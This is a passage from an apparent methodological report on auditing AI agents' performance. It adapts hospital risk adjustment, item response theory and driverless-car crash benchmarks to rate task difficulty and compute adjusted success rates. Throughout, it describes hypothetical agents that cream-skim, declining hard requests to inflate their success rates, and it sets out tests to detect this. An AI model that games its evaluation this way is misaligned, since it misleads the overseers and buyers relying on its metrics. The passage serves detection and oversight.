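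Suppose Agents C and D each attempt the same 100 requests. Among other agents, runs of under 50 steps succeed 90% of the time and longer runs succeed 40% of the time, mostly because an agent that has gone wrong keeps taking steps. Agent C has 80 short runs and 20 long ones, and succeeds 80 times. Agent D has 20 short runs and 80 long ones, and succeeds 50 times. If the auditor treats long runs as hard tasks, they will expect 80 successes from Agent C (72 + 8) and 50 from Agent D (18 + 32). Both agents then appear to perform exactly as expected, although Agent D completed 30 fewer of the same requests.

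Real agents show a similar pattern. Frigo, Saladino and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic SysAdmin*, tested ten models on questions about computer networks and found that wrong runs generally involved more work than right ones. One model, GLM-5, read an average of 4.6 configuration files when it was wrong and 2.7 when it was right. Harder questions probably explain some of that difference, so effort reflects both the task and the agent. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, held the tasks constant in a simulator and found that two ways of working both completed all 121 code edits, but one used 91% fewer tokens. In the type-error experiment, the runs that quit were much shorter when there were more errors to fix, so an auditor who rated difficulty by the number of steps would have called the larger job easier.

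The auditor should rate the request as it first arrived. If an agent asks questions and the user then mentions a second fault, the task has grown partly because of what the agent did. A person or another agent can still attempt the request weeks later to rate its difficulty, provided they start from the stored version and don't know what the audited agent did with it.

### Ratings by people

One way to rate a task is to time people doing it. METR did this for its time horizons, using people who had relevant knowledge but were new to the particular task. According to *BRIDGE* (2026), the analysis covered 170 tasks. METR then fitted an S-shaped curve relating a model's success to the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of the time counts as an equal step in difficulty (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026).

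Timing a skilled person on 300 requests that take an hour each requires 300 hours of work, and one person's time is a noisy measure of how long others would take. Experts can estimate the times instead, which costs less but adds error.

Human time also predicts agents' success better at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human times on 228 software tasks with the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty for the models rose steadily with the logarithm of human time at most lengths, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Much customer-service work probably takes a person that long. If the same pattern held in customer service, bands based on human time would barely separate easy complaints from hard ones.

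*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports a related problem on computer-use tasks. Five models' average score was below 0.3 out of 1 on 76.3% of the tasks that would take a skilled person over two hours, 57.4% of those that would take between 30 minutes and two hours, and 44.4% of those that would take under 30 minutes. The models did badly more often on tasks that take people longer, but they also did badly on nearly half of the quick ones, apparently because of the demands of reading and operating a screen.

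Experts can also read each request and label it easy, medium or hard, which takes minutes rather than hours. Frigo and colleagues labeled their ten questions this way and then ran 24,000 trials. Two of the three "hard" questions turned out to be routine. One asked whether outsiders could copy a server's address records, and capable models answered it correctly at least 98% of the time. Most of the smaller models failed the third, which asked for the shortest complete list of the network's subdivisions. Two "easy" questions were harder than labeled. Llama 3.1 correctly identified which devices had several addresses only 33% of the time, and which had the most addresses only 10% of the time.

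The size of the network predicted difficulty no better. The best small model always failed the question about subdivisions on both the simplest network and the most complex one, but solved it on three others. Frigo and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends mainly on the kind of reasoning a question needs, such as comparing items or finding a minimal set. Some of the odd results could come from the automatic marking, and ten questions are too few to show that expert labels are unreliable in general. Still, an auditor shouldn't rely on labels that nobody has compared with results.

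Labels worked much better when the difficulty was built into the tasks. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) introduces ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in business software. A program generated the tasks and controlled features such as the number of orders, suppliers and production steps. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in five attempts.

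| How the agent used the software | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Through code | 70.5% | 22.3% |
| Through a web browser | 46.5% | 7.7% |
| With mouse clicks, typing and screenshots | 56.0% | 9.5% |

Ten practitioners contributed a total of about 40 hours, and each further task took almost no extra work. Real requests don't come with such settings, but an auditor could count similar features in them. The auditor would have to test whether each feature makes a task harder or easier. In ERP-Bench, tasks that started with more sales orders in the system were slightly easier, since less work remained.

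Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, used a comparable method for health-care administration. They grouped tasks into bands by the number of tool calls and the depth of the decisions involved. Counting steps is safe if the steps come from a reference solution instead of the agent under test. But their checks also included having a person walk through each task completely and having at least one health-care worker and five of the researchers review it. An operator with thousands of requests could do that only for a sample.

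### Success of a reference panel

An auditor can rate how hard each stored request is for agents by giving it to a reference panel of other agents and recording the share that succeed. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) put the average cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, at $350 to $500, or about 70 cents to a dollar per attempt. At that price, having five agents each attempt 10,000 requests would cost $35,000 to $50,000. Office work can cost far more. Rana and Ivanov report about $5 a task for GPT-5.5 working through code, and about $77 for Claude Opus 4.7 working through a browser.

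The panel also needs a safe copy of the original setting because five agents can't, for example, each refund the same customer. Somebody has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. A small panel gives coarse ratings, since five agents with one attempt each can produce only six success rates.

The audited agent's own results must stay out of the panel. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, give a formula that does this. For task *t* and audited agent *a*, with *n* agents in total, the rating is

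*p* = (successes on *t* by agents other than *a*) ÷ (*n* − 1)

Suppose the four other agents on the panel each succeed on 60 of 100 tasks, while the audited agent succeeds on 40, which is 20 fewer than expected. If the auditor adds the audited agent to the panel, the expected number drops to 56 and the shortfall to 16. If the agent were the whole panel, it would always do exactly as well as expected. The agent also has results only for tasks it accepted, so including them would put accepted and declined requests on different scales.

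New York's pooled surgical records include each hospital's own patients, but each hospital has little effect on the average because there are many of them. A single AI agent, however, can account for most of the records in its pool. For example, if an audit of Codex used all the pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* as its reference, it would largely compare Codex with itself, because Codex wrote most of them.

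### Item response theory

A raw success rate depends on which agents tried the task. Item response theory, a method from exam scoring, corrects for this by estimating the difficulty of tasks and the ability of agents together. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b* on the same scale. The agent's chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*))

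When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the chance of success, so the analyst has to fix a zero point, for example by setting the average ability to 0.

*CWE-bench* (2026) applies this model to 250 computer-security tasks. Every agent attempted each task four times. For a task of median difficulty, the model predicts success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for three tiers of agents. If that task's difficulty is set at 0, the formula gives the abilities below, which can then be used to calculate the chance of success on a task one point harder.

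| Tier of agents | Ability (θ) | Success on the median task (*b* = 0) | Success on a harder task (*b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 1.21 | 77% | 55% |
| Middle | 0.45 | 61% | 37% |
| Weakest | −0.32 | 42% | 21% |

Suppose that only the strongest agents tried one task, only the weakest tried another, and both groups succeeded half the time. Despite the equal raw success rates, the model would estimate a difficulty of 1.21 for the first task and −0.32 for the second. A middle-tier agent would have a 32% chance of succeeding on the first and a 68% chance on the second.

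The correction assumes that agents differ only in overall ability and find the same tasks hard. It also works best if the panel attempts every task it receives. If panel agents decline the tasks they would have failed, the records contain mostly successes and the fitted difficulties come out too low. The estimates are imprecise for tasks that every agent solves or none does, because the results show only that the difficulty lies outside the panel's range of ability.

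Fitted difficulty can also reflect faults in the task. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, describe a software task whose instructions left out necessary information. Agents succeeded on it 9% of the time, although a prediction from its description and other features put it close to average difficulty. A large gap between predicted and fitted difficulty is a good reason for a person to read the task. A fault in the marking may do little harm to a comparison of success rates, since the audited agent faces the same marking. But it would mislead anyone who took the difficulty band to show how demanding the work was.

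### Predicting success from the request text

To save money, an auditor can run the panel on a random sample of requests and train a statistical model to predict the difficulty of the rest. Ge and colleagues first used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of tasks that agents had already tried. They then described each task using a language model's grades on questions such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs, and embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. They fitted a regression to predict difficulty from the grades and embeddings, and used the Rasch formula to convert each prediction into a chance of success. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that their version of this approach uses 25 times fewer tokens than ten panel attempts per task.

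These studies mostly measure discrimination, or how well the ratings separate successes from failures. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows Ge and colleagues' results with the language model's grades, on tasks not used to fit the regression.

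| Set of tasks | No task information | Problem statement only | Also code, tests and solution | Best possible with this method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder faults) | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
| GSO (making software faster) | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.799 | 0.932 |

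Including the problem statement improved the ratings on three of the four task sets but not on GSO, where the difficulty presumably lies in the code. An auditor of live work would usually have the code too, but no solution exists when a request arrives. The fullest ratings in the table use the solution, so they break the rule that ratings rely only on information available before the agent decides. Leaving out the solution lowered the score only from 0.845 to 0.833 on SWE-bench Verified, but from 0.774 to 0.728 on GSO.

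Rating difficulty using only information available before the agent decided may reduce accuracy less than one would expect. Ge and colleagues scored 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified by combining grades and embeddings. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) notes that this score is within the range for systems that watch an agent at work.

However, all of these AUCs overstate how well the ratings measure difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer found that giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task. They therefore tested whether predictions ranked tasks correctly by difficulty, using 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The rank correlation, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.399 when the training data included similar tasks. It fell to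 0.225 on benchmarks the model hadn't seen. In a related test, the predictions correctly ordered about 68% of pairs of tasks from the same benchmark, or 60% if the benchmark was new. More information may not help much. In *Messier* (2026), adding the environment, the available actions and the correct answer to the instructions raised a similar score only from 0.263 to 0.298.

A language model can also rate difficulty without any panel results. Asgari and colleagues had a model score tasks from 1 to 4, either overall or on separate factors such as how hard a fault is to locate. Agents failed 53.0% of the tasks in the hardest-rated fifth of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks.

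Text-based ratings are probably accurate enough to sort requests into two or three broad difficulty bands, at least where the auditor has panel results for similar work, but too imprecise to rank individual requests with confidence. An agent may also notice difficulty that isn't reflected in the ratings, and this problem needs separate tests.

### Checking discrimination and calibration

Ratings can put tasks in the right order and still give the wrong probabilities. They are calibrated when predicted success matches actual success, so that agents succeed on about 70% of the tasks rated at 70%. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted they would succeed 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Subtracting 55 points from every forecast would correct the average without changing the order of the tasks.

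Calibration matters in an audit because the expected number of successes is the sum of the tasks' rated probabilities of success. If every rating is 10 percentage points too high, the expected number for 1,000 tasks is 100 too high, and an ordinary agent looks worse than it is.

The auditor checks both properties on requests that the panel attempted but that the auditor did not use to build the ratings. For discrimination, the auditor calculates the AUC separately for each panel agent and averages the results, so differences in ability between agents can't inflate the figure. Ratings with no information score 0.5. For calibration, the auditor compares predicted with actual success in each band, as in this invented example.

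| Band | Requests | Predicted success | Panel's actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 80% | 90% |
| Medium | 300 | 60% | 60% |
| Hard | 300 | 40% | 27% |
| All | 1,000 | 62% | 62% |

The ratings would reward cream-skimming, even though they look perfect overall. An agent of ordinary ability would have 360 successes against an expected 320 if it took only the easy requests, and about 80 against an expected 120 if it took only the hard ones. The auditor can correct the ratings by replacing each band's predicted rate with the panel's actual rate, and should then test the corrected ratings on fresh requests. It is also worth comparing predicted and actual rates for each type of request, because errors on billing questions and technical faults can cancel out too.

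The check needs many requests. If the true success rate is 60%, the rate in a sample of 100 will typically fall between 50% and 70%, a range too wide to detect a 10-point error. With 400 requests, the range narrows to about 55% to 65%.

### When ratings go out of date

A new version of a model can change which tasks are hard. If it improves equally on everything, the tasks stay in the same order of difficulty and only the agents' abilities rise. But if it learns to read screenshots, only the tasks that involve them become easier, and the old bands no longer group tasks of similar difficulty. The new version's training data may also include the solution to an old task. Krsteski and Meyer mention a software task that others had identified as such a case, and on which agents did better than its features predicted.

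There is little direct evidence on how quickly ratings go out of date. The closest comes from tests on unfamiliar tasks. In one, rank correlation fell from 0.399 to 0.225. Ge and colleagues' best AUC on SWE-bench Pro also fell, from 0.763 to 0.696, when the training data included no tasks from that set. Changes to the software around a model may matter as much as a new model. Frigo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Ministral 3, a small model, from 43% to 88% by letting it plan and look up information in steps, but the same setup lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy from 34% to 11%.

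An auditor can check for drift by keeping a fixed set of reference requests and running an updated panel on them whenever the log shows a new model version or a major change in tools. If the requests rank in roughly the same order of difficulty as before, the auditor can keep the existing bands. Otherwise, the bands need to be estimated again. The reference requests should stay private so they don't end up in training data.

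Updating the panel also raises the standard. An agent that succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks matches a panel that averages 60 but falls short of a newer panel that averages 75, even though the agent hasn't changed. To follow one agent over time, the auditor should keep the old panel's results and report them beside the new ones.

A panel can also hide the audited agent's weaknesses by sharing them. Suppose the agent completes 30 of 100 tasks that involve reading a chart, and the panel consists of other products built on the same model, which also average 30. The agent appears to do as well as expected, although people might complete 90. The panel should include models from several developers, but even that won't reveal a weakness that all current models have, such as the difficulty with screens that *OSWorld 2.0* found on tasks that are quick for people, so the auditor should also have people attempt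 a sample of the requests. A buyer choosing between agents can use the panel's results as the standard, but one deciding whether to replace staff needs the human results.

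## Calculating the adjusted success rate and testing which tasks were accepted

Once every request has a difficulty rating, the auditor can calculate how many of an agent's accepted tasks a reference group would have completed. This number, the expected successes (*E*), is the sum of the group's chances of success on those *n* tasks:

*E* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

The observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) compares the agent's actual successes with that sum, and the adjusted success rate turns the ratio back into a percentage:

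O/E = actual successes ÷ *E*

Adjusted success rate = O/E × *R*

Here *R* is the reference group's success rate on the whole request population. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, describe much the same calculation for deaths after heart procedures. Because they count deaths rather than successes, a ratio above 1 is bad for a hospital but good for an agent.

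Agents A and B from the opening example again receive 600 easy requests and 400 hard ones. The reference group succeeds on 90% of the easy requests and 40% of the hard ones, so *R* is 70%. Both agents have the same ability as the reference group. Agent A accepts everything, and this time Agent B accepts 570 easy requests and 80 hard ones. Agent B's expected number of successes is 570 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.4 = 545.

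| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks accepted | 1,000 | 650 |
| Actual successes | 700 | 545 |
| Raw success rate | 70% | 83.8% |
| Expected successes (*E*) | 700 | 545 |
| O/E | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adjusted success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Easy requests accepted | 100% | 95% |
| Hard requests accepted | 100% | 20% |
| Successes per request received | 70% | 54.5% |

Risk adjustment removes Agent B's false lead of almost 14 points. But it does not show that Agent B turned away four out of five hard requests, because it leaves out declined requests. The last three rows do show a difference, but the auditor needs a log of every request to fill them in.

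Successes per request received can be broken down further. The reference group would have had 700 successes on all 1,000 requests, and Agent B had 545, or 78% of that number. This percentage is the product of Agent B's O/E (1.00) and the share of the expected successes that lay in the tasks it accepted (0.78), so the whole shortfall comes from declining tasks. An agent that accepted everything and succeeded 545 times would also score 78%, but its shortfall would come entirely from poor work. This breakdown doesn't detect cream-skimming, because an agent that declined 22% of the easy requests and 22% of the hard ones at random would have almost the same figures as Agent B. Only the acceptance rates in each difficulty band distinguish the two.

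The ratio also causes problems when success is common. On easy tasks, where the reference group succeeds 90% of the time, even a perfect agent can't have an O/E above 1.11. On hard tasks the limit is 2.5. An agent that took only hard tasks and completed 60% of them would have an O/E of 1.5 and an adjusted success rate of 105%, which is impossible. Hospitals seldom have this problem because they count deaths, which are fairly rare. Counting failures instead distorts the comparison in a different way. An agent that fails on 5% of easy tasks has half the expected failures but only about 6% more successes than expected. The auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results.

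### Why two adjusted rates may not be comparable

The calculation above is called indirect standardization. It applies the reference group's success rates to each agent's own case mix, so it compares each agent with the reference group but isn't strictly valid for comparing two agents. If an agent is better or worse than the reference group by the same proportion in every band, its case mix doesn't affect the ratio. Otherwise, its case mix can change the ratio a great deal.

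*Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of two hospitals that provide identical care. At both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die, while the national rates are 6% and 2%. Urgent patients make up 20% of the first hospital's patients and 80% of the second's. On a scale where 100 means as many deaths as expected, the first hospital scores 136 and the second scores 61. The second hospital looks more than twice as good only because it has more urgent patients, who die less often at both hospitals than they do nationally.

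Agents can have the same problem. Suppose two copies of one agent each complete 95% of the easy tasks they attempt and 30% of the hard ones. If one copy accepts all 1,000 requests and the other accepts the same 650 as Agent B, their adjusted success rates are 69.0% and 72.6%. The copy that skims has the higher adjusted rate because it mostly takes tasks on which it beats the reference group. If the agent were comparatively strong on hard tasks, skimming would lower its adjusted rate.

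Direct standardization avoids this by applying each agent's own success rates to a common case mix. For both copies, the result is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 30% = 69%. But this method depends heavily on bands in which an agent has few results. Agent B attempted only 80 hard tasks, but its success rate on them would count for 40% of the total. Chance alone could move its directly standardized rate by about 4.5 points either way, compared with about 2 points for the indirect rate. If Agent B had accepted no hard tasks, the auditor couldn't calculate a direct rate.

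Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, show how a missing patient group can distort a comparison between hospitals. In their example, one hospital has death rates 20% higher than another's for both adults and elderly patients, but it admits no children. If the calculation simply leaves out the children, the worse hospital appears 20% better. Rescaling the remaining weights makes it appear 7% worse, which is the right direction but understates the 20% difference.

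They propose grouping patients by predicted risk instead of by each combination of age, diagnosis and other traits. They tested this on about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, using a model with more than 5,000 such combinations. Every hospital had some combinations with no patients. Two of the eight worst hospitals under ordinary direct standardization were not among the worst 40 under the new method. The new method's results were close to those of indirect standardization.

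An audit's difficulty bands are already groups of this kind. Nicholl and colleagues recommend about ten groups where possible, but ratings based on a request's text may be accurate enough for only two or three. An agent that picks the easiest tasks within a wide band will still look better than it is.

The distortion from indirect standardization may be small when case mixes are similar. Pouw and colleagues recalculated the scores of 61 Dutch hospitals as if each had the average share of urgent patients. The scores changed by between −2.6% and +5.5%, and the five best and five worst hospitals stayed the same. But half of those hospitals had between 60% and 68% urgent patients. The agents' case mixes differ much more, with hard tasks making up 40% of Agent A's work and 12% of Agent B's. An auditor comparing agents should therefore publish each one's success rate by band alongside the adjusted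 rate.

### Matching each case with similar cases

Another way to find an expected result is to look at similar cases handled by others. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025) built a surgical report card this way from Medicare records in *Assessing Hospital Surgical Quality*. For every surgical patient at a hospital, a computer selected, from more than 2.6 million candidates, ten patients from typical hospitals across the country and ten from well-resourced ones. Of 200 characteristics, it matched the type of operation exactly in almost every case, then balanced the rest, such as other illnesses, age and neighborhood poverty, across the groups as a whole.

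At a large urban teaching hospital, 3.83% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 5.17% of matched patients at typical hospitals. At a regional hospital, 5.29% died, compared with 4.28% of matched patients, and its grades for orthopedic surgery were particularly poor. Of the 20 Pennsylvania hospitals that performed the most surgery, five had significantly higher death rates than matched patients at well-resourced hospitals. Three of those five differences remained significant after correction for the 20 comparisons.

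Silber and colleagues argue that matching is fairer than the usual regression models, in which a hospital's grade can depend partly on patients unlike any it treats. Matching also makes it easy to examine one kind of patient at a time. But the matched patients reflect each hospital's own case mix, so comparing two hospitals' grades has the same weakness as it does with indirect standardization.

The report card also includes only patients who had surgery, so it doesn't show which patients were refused, just as O/E doesn't show which requests Agent B declined. Silber and colleagues suggest that a hospital with persistently poor results for some patients might raise its grades by referring those patients to better-equipped hospitals. Such referrals could be good for the patients, but a reader couldn't distinguish them from cream-skimming using the grades alone.

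An auditor of AI agents can often improve on matching by having a reference panel attempt the same request. Matching is more useful when nobody can rerun the request, as with a live phone call. The auditor could then compare each call with ten others on the same topic, in the same difficulty band and with similar customer histories.

### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Risk adjustment is already used to evaluate one kind of AI system, driverless cars. Some streets have far more crashes than others, so a car's crash record depends on where it drives. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. It then reweights the human rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without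 a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The cars crash slightly more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but their advantage over local human drivers is larger in San Francisco. Against the Los Angeles benchmark for human drivers, the same San Francisco record would be only 73% better, so the choice of benchmark changes the result considerably.

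Researchers outside the company have also found a large difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysis in which Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. This doesn't contradict the company's figure, because the two cover different kinds of crash.

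Counting crashes the same way for driverless cars and human drivers is harder. Operators of driverless cars have to report even minor contact, while people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for this. If it does so by dividing by 0.68, the uncorrected benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and the overall reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

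Jang found other mismatches. Researchers often treat a towed car as a sign of a serious crash, but operators also tow driverless cars that are barely damaged and can't resume driving. When any tow counted as serious, crashes while reversing seemed to make up about ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, no such crashes remained. About half of the crashed driverless cars were empty, so they had no passengers to injure, which explained about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes caused injury.

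An auditor needs to define success the same way for the agent and the reference group. Suppose an agent's software repairs count as failures if they fail automated tests, while a human team's repairs count as failures only if someone complains. The human success rate will then be too high, and the agent will look worse in comparison than it should.

Crash comparisons, like the adjusted success rate, don't show which tasks were avoided. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that these comparisons depend on geography and operating conditions as well as on miles driven. A well-chosen benchmark could remove the unfair advantage of a company that kept its cars off difficult roads, but an auditor would still need the trip requests to learn which trips the company had avoided.

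### The acceptance test

The acceptance test checks whether an agent accepts fewer hard requests than easy ones, and whether legitimate reasons explain the difference. Its simplest result is the acceptance gap, which is the acceptance rate for easy requests minus the rate for hard ones. For Agent B, the gap is 95% − 20% = 75 percentage points. With this many requests, chance could account for only about 4 of those points.

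To allow for several influences at once, the auditor can fit a logistic regression, which estimates how each recorded fact changes the odds of acceptance. If *a* is the probability that the agent accepts a request, the model is

log(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)) = β₀ + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × control₁ + β₃ × control₂ + …

The difficulty variable can be 1 for a hard request and 0 for an easy one, or a rating on a finer scale. A negative β₁ means the agent accepts hard requests less often than easy ones with the same control values. Agent B's odds of accepting are 19 to 1 for an easy request (570 against 30) and 1 to 4 for a hard one (80 against 320). The odds differ by a factor of 76, so without controls β₁ is −log 76, or about −4.3. Few readers will find that coefficient meaningful, so the auditor should convert it back into acceptance rates.

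The controls account for legitimate reasons to decline, such as a rule against the task, a missing permission, a full queue or a colleague who is better at the work. Suppose 10 of the easy requests and 150 of the hard ones needed systems that Agent B couldn't access, and it declined them all. Among the remaining requests, it accepted 570 of 590 easy ones (97%) and 80 of 250 hard ones (32%). Missing permissions explain about 10 percentage points of the original gap in acceptance rates, leaving about 65 unexplained.

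A badly chosen control can hide cream-skimming. If the auditor controls for the agent's stated reason, an agent that labels every hard request "out of scope" will appear to have no preference for easy work. Controlling for request length could have a similar effect, because longer requests are often harder, but length is seldom a good reason to decline. The controls should be facts that the surrounding software recorded before the agent decided. The auditor should also publish the gap before and after adding each control, so readers can see how much it explains.

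Anthropic's March 2026 regression shows why this matters, although it tested success instead of acceptance. Experienced users' advantage in success rate shrank when the regression controlled for the task, then partly returned when further controls were added. Anthropic used Claude to judge success, and none of these controls would correct a bias in Claude's judgments.

The same data suggest that the education needed to understand a request may be a poor measure of its difficulty for Claude. People with more experience wrote requests that took more education to understand, by almost one year of schooling for each extra year of use, but the effect of the task controls implies that their mix of tasks was somewhat more favorable to success. An acceptance test that measured difficulty by schooling could therefore miss an agent's real preferences.

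A stricter version of the test keeps only the requests that the agent should have attempted because, by the earlier comparison, trying was worth more than handing off. A good agent would accept nearly all of these in every band. This version requires good estimates of how well other workers would have done, which the auditor may not have.

Plotting the acceptance rate against the rated chance of success also helps, because the shape of the curve may suggest a cause. If acceptance drops sharply near a 50% chance, the agent may have learned from a scoring rule that subtracts a point for each failure. If it drops near the chance below which an attempt loses money, pricing is a more likely explanation. Inaccurate ratings would make either drop more gradual, so a smooth curve doesn't rule out these causes.

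### Comparing agents that receive different requests

Agents on the market rarely receive the same work. Anthropic found that paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, its most capable class of models, for 55% of computing tasks but 45% of educational ones. For every extra $10 an hour that people earn for a task, the share of conversations with Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points across Claude.ai and by 2.8 points among businesses using the API. If better-paid tasks are also harder, a raw comparison of success rates would understate how much better Opus is than the cheaper models.

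Overall acceptance rates can mislead in the same way. Agent B accepts 65% of its requests. If it received 900 easy requests and 100 hard ones and accepted each kind at the same rate as before, it would accept 87.5%. The auditor should compare agents within each band, or apply each agent's acceptance rates to a common mix of requests. The second method is direct standardization again. Here it works well even for an agent that declines every hard request, because the agent's acceptance rate on hard tasks is zero, whereas its success rate on them is undefined.

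The auditor can fit one regression to all the agents and estimate a separate β₁ for each. The difference between two agents' values shows whether difficulty deters one more than the other. However, the comparison is reliable only for kinds of requests that both agents receive. If one agent handles only billing and another only technical faults, the comparison relies on extrapolating how each would treat the other's requests. The best solution is for the operator to send each agent a small random share of incoming requests, which it can decline as usual. These two sets of requests will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded.

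### Small samples

A small hospital can have a high adjusted death rate by chance. *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* (Pitocco and Sexton, 2017) describes a New York hospital that treated 42 pneumonia patients in 2013, of whom two died. Its patients were at low risk (expected death rate 2.06%), so its O/E was 2.31 and its adjusted death rate was 10.65%, compared with 4.6% statewide. The state's 95% confidence interval for the adjusted rate ran from 1.29% to 38.45%. A hospital performing as expected would have two or more deaths among 42 such patients about 21% of the time. A hospital with ten times as many patients and 20 deaths would have the same adjusted rate, but if it were performing as expected, the chance of at least that many deaths would be only about 0.06%.

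Pitocco and Sexton want the state to publish these probabilities instead of the adjusted rate because, they argue, the public misreads confidence intervals. They also interpret the adjusted rate as the share of New York's patients who would have died if one hospital had treated them all. Direct standardization estimates that share. The adjusted rate comes from indirect standardization, so it has that meaning only if the hospital's ratio of actual to expected deaths is the same for every kind of patient.

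The standard deviation of an agent's number of successes, which measures how much that number typically varies by chance, is the square root of the sum of *p* × (1 − *p*) over its accepted tasks. For Agent B this is about 8.4. An agent of its ability would usually succeed on 529 to 561 of those 650 tasks, for an O/E of 0.97 to 1.03. On the 80 hard tasks alone, it would usually succeed on about 23 to 41, for an O/E of roughly 0.73 to 1.27. Because Agent B declines most hard requests, the auditor also has little evidence of how well it handles them.

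The true uncertainty is larger, because these ranges are calculated as if the reference rates were exact. If the panel's 40% success rate on hard tasks comes from 400 attempts, it could be off by about 5 points, which would change Agent A's expected successes by almost 20. The ranges are also calculated as if one result didn't affect another. A broken tool can make an agent fail fifty similar tasks in an afternoon, and the auditor learns little more from those fifty failures than from one. The auditor should therefore group results that share a cause before calculating a range.

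New York deals with small numbers by excluding hospitals with fewer than 30 cases of a condition. Pitocco and Sexton found that this rule excluded 52% of the patients who had part of the esophagus removed. Across the ten conditions and procedures they studied, the excluded patients had 73% higher odds of dying, before any adjustment for illness. An audit with a similar minimum could omit the specialized tasks that an agent is most likely to avoid.

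A hierarchical model keeps small samples but trusts them less. It treats the agents' true success rates as varying around an average and pulls each agent's result toward that average, which statisticians call shrinkage. A simple version is

estimate = *w* × agent's own rate + (1 − *w*) × average rate

*w* = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here τ measures how much true rates vary between agents, and σ measures the chance error in this agent's result. Suppose the average adjusted rate is 70% and τ is 5 points. An agent that scores 85% on 20 tasks has a σ of about 10 points, so *w* is 0.19 and its estimated rate is 73%. With the same score on 1,000 tasks, σ would be about 1.4 points and the estimated rate would be 84%. The model can estimate each agent's acceptance gap in the same way.

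Shrinkage reduces the effect of bad luck on an agent's estimated success rate, but it can also overstate the rate for poor agents with short records. If agents with little experience of a task tend to do worse, pulling their estimates toward the overall average makes those estimates too high. The auditor can reduce this error by including the amount of experience in the model. A vendor might also release a "new" agent every month to keep its estimate near the average. Auditors should therefore link versions that differ only slightly.

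### Funnel plots and false alarms

When an audit covers many agents, some will look unusually good or bad by chance. A funnel plot shows each agent's adjusted success rate against the number of tasks it attempted, with limits that narrow as the number of tasks grows. For an average rate of *R* and *n* tasks, the limits are roughly *R* ± *z* × √(*R*(1 − *R*) ÷ *n*), where *z* is 1.96 for limits that contain 95% of ordinary agents and 3.09 for 99.8%. If *R* is 70%, the limits are as follows.

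| Tasks attempted | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% to 83% | 50% to 90% |
| 100 | 61% to 79% | 56% to 84% |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 66% to 74% |

*Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots* explains that health researchers commonly use both 95% and 99.8% limits. Among 200 agents that are all exactly average, about ten would fall outside the 95% limits, but probably none or one would fall outside the 99.8% limits. If the auditor also checks each agent on ten types of request, false alarms rise to about 100 with the 95% limits and about four with the 99.8% limits.

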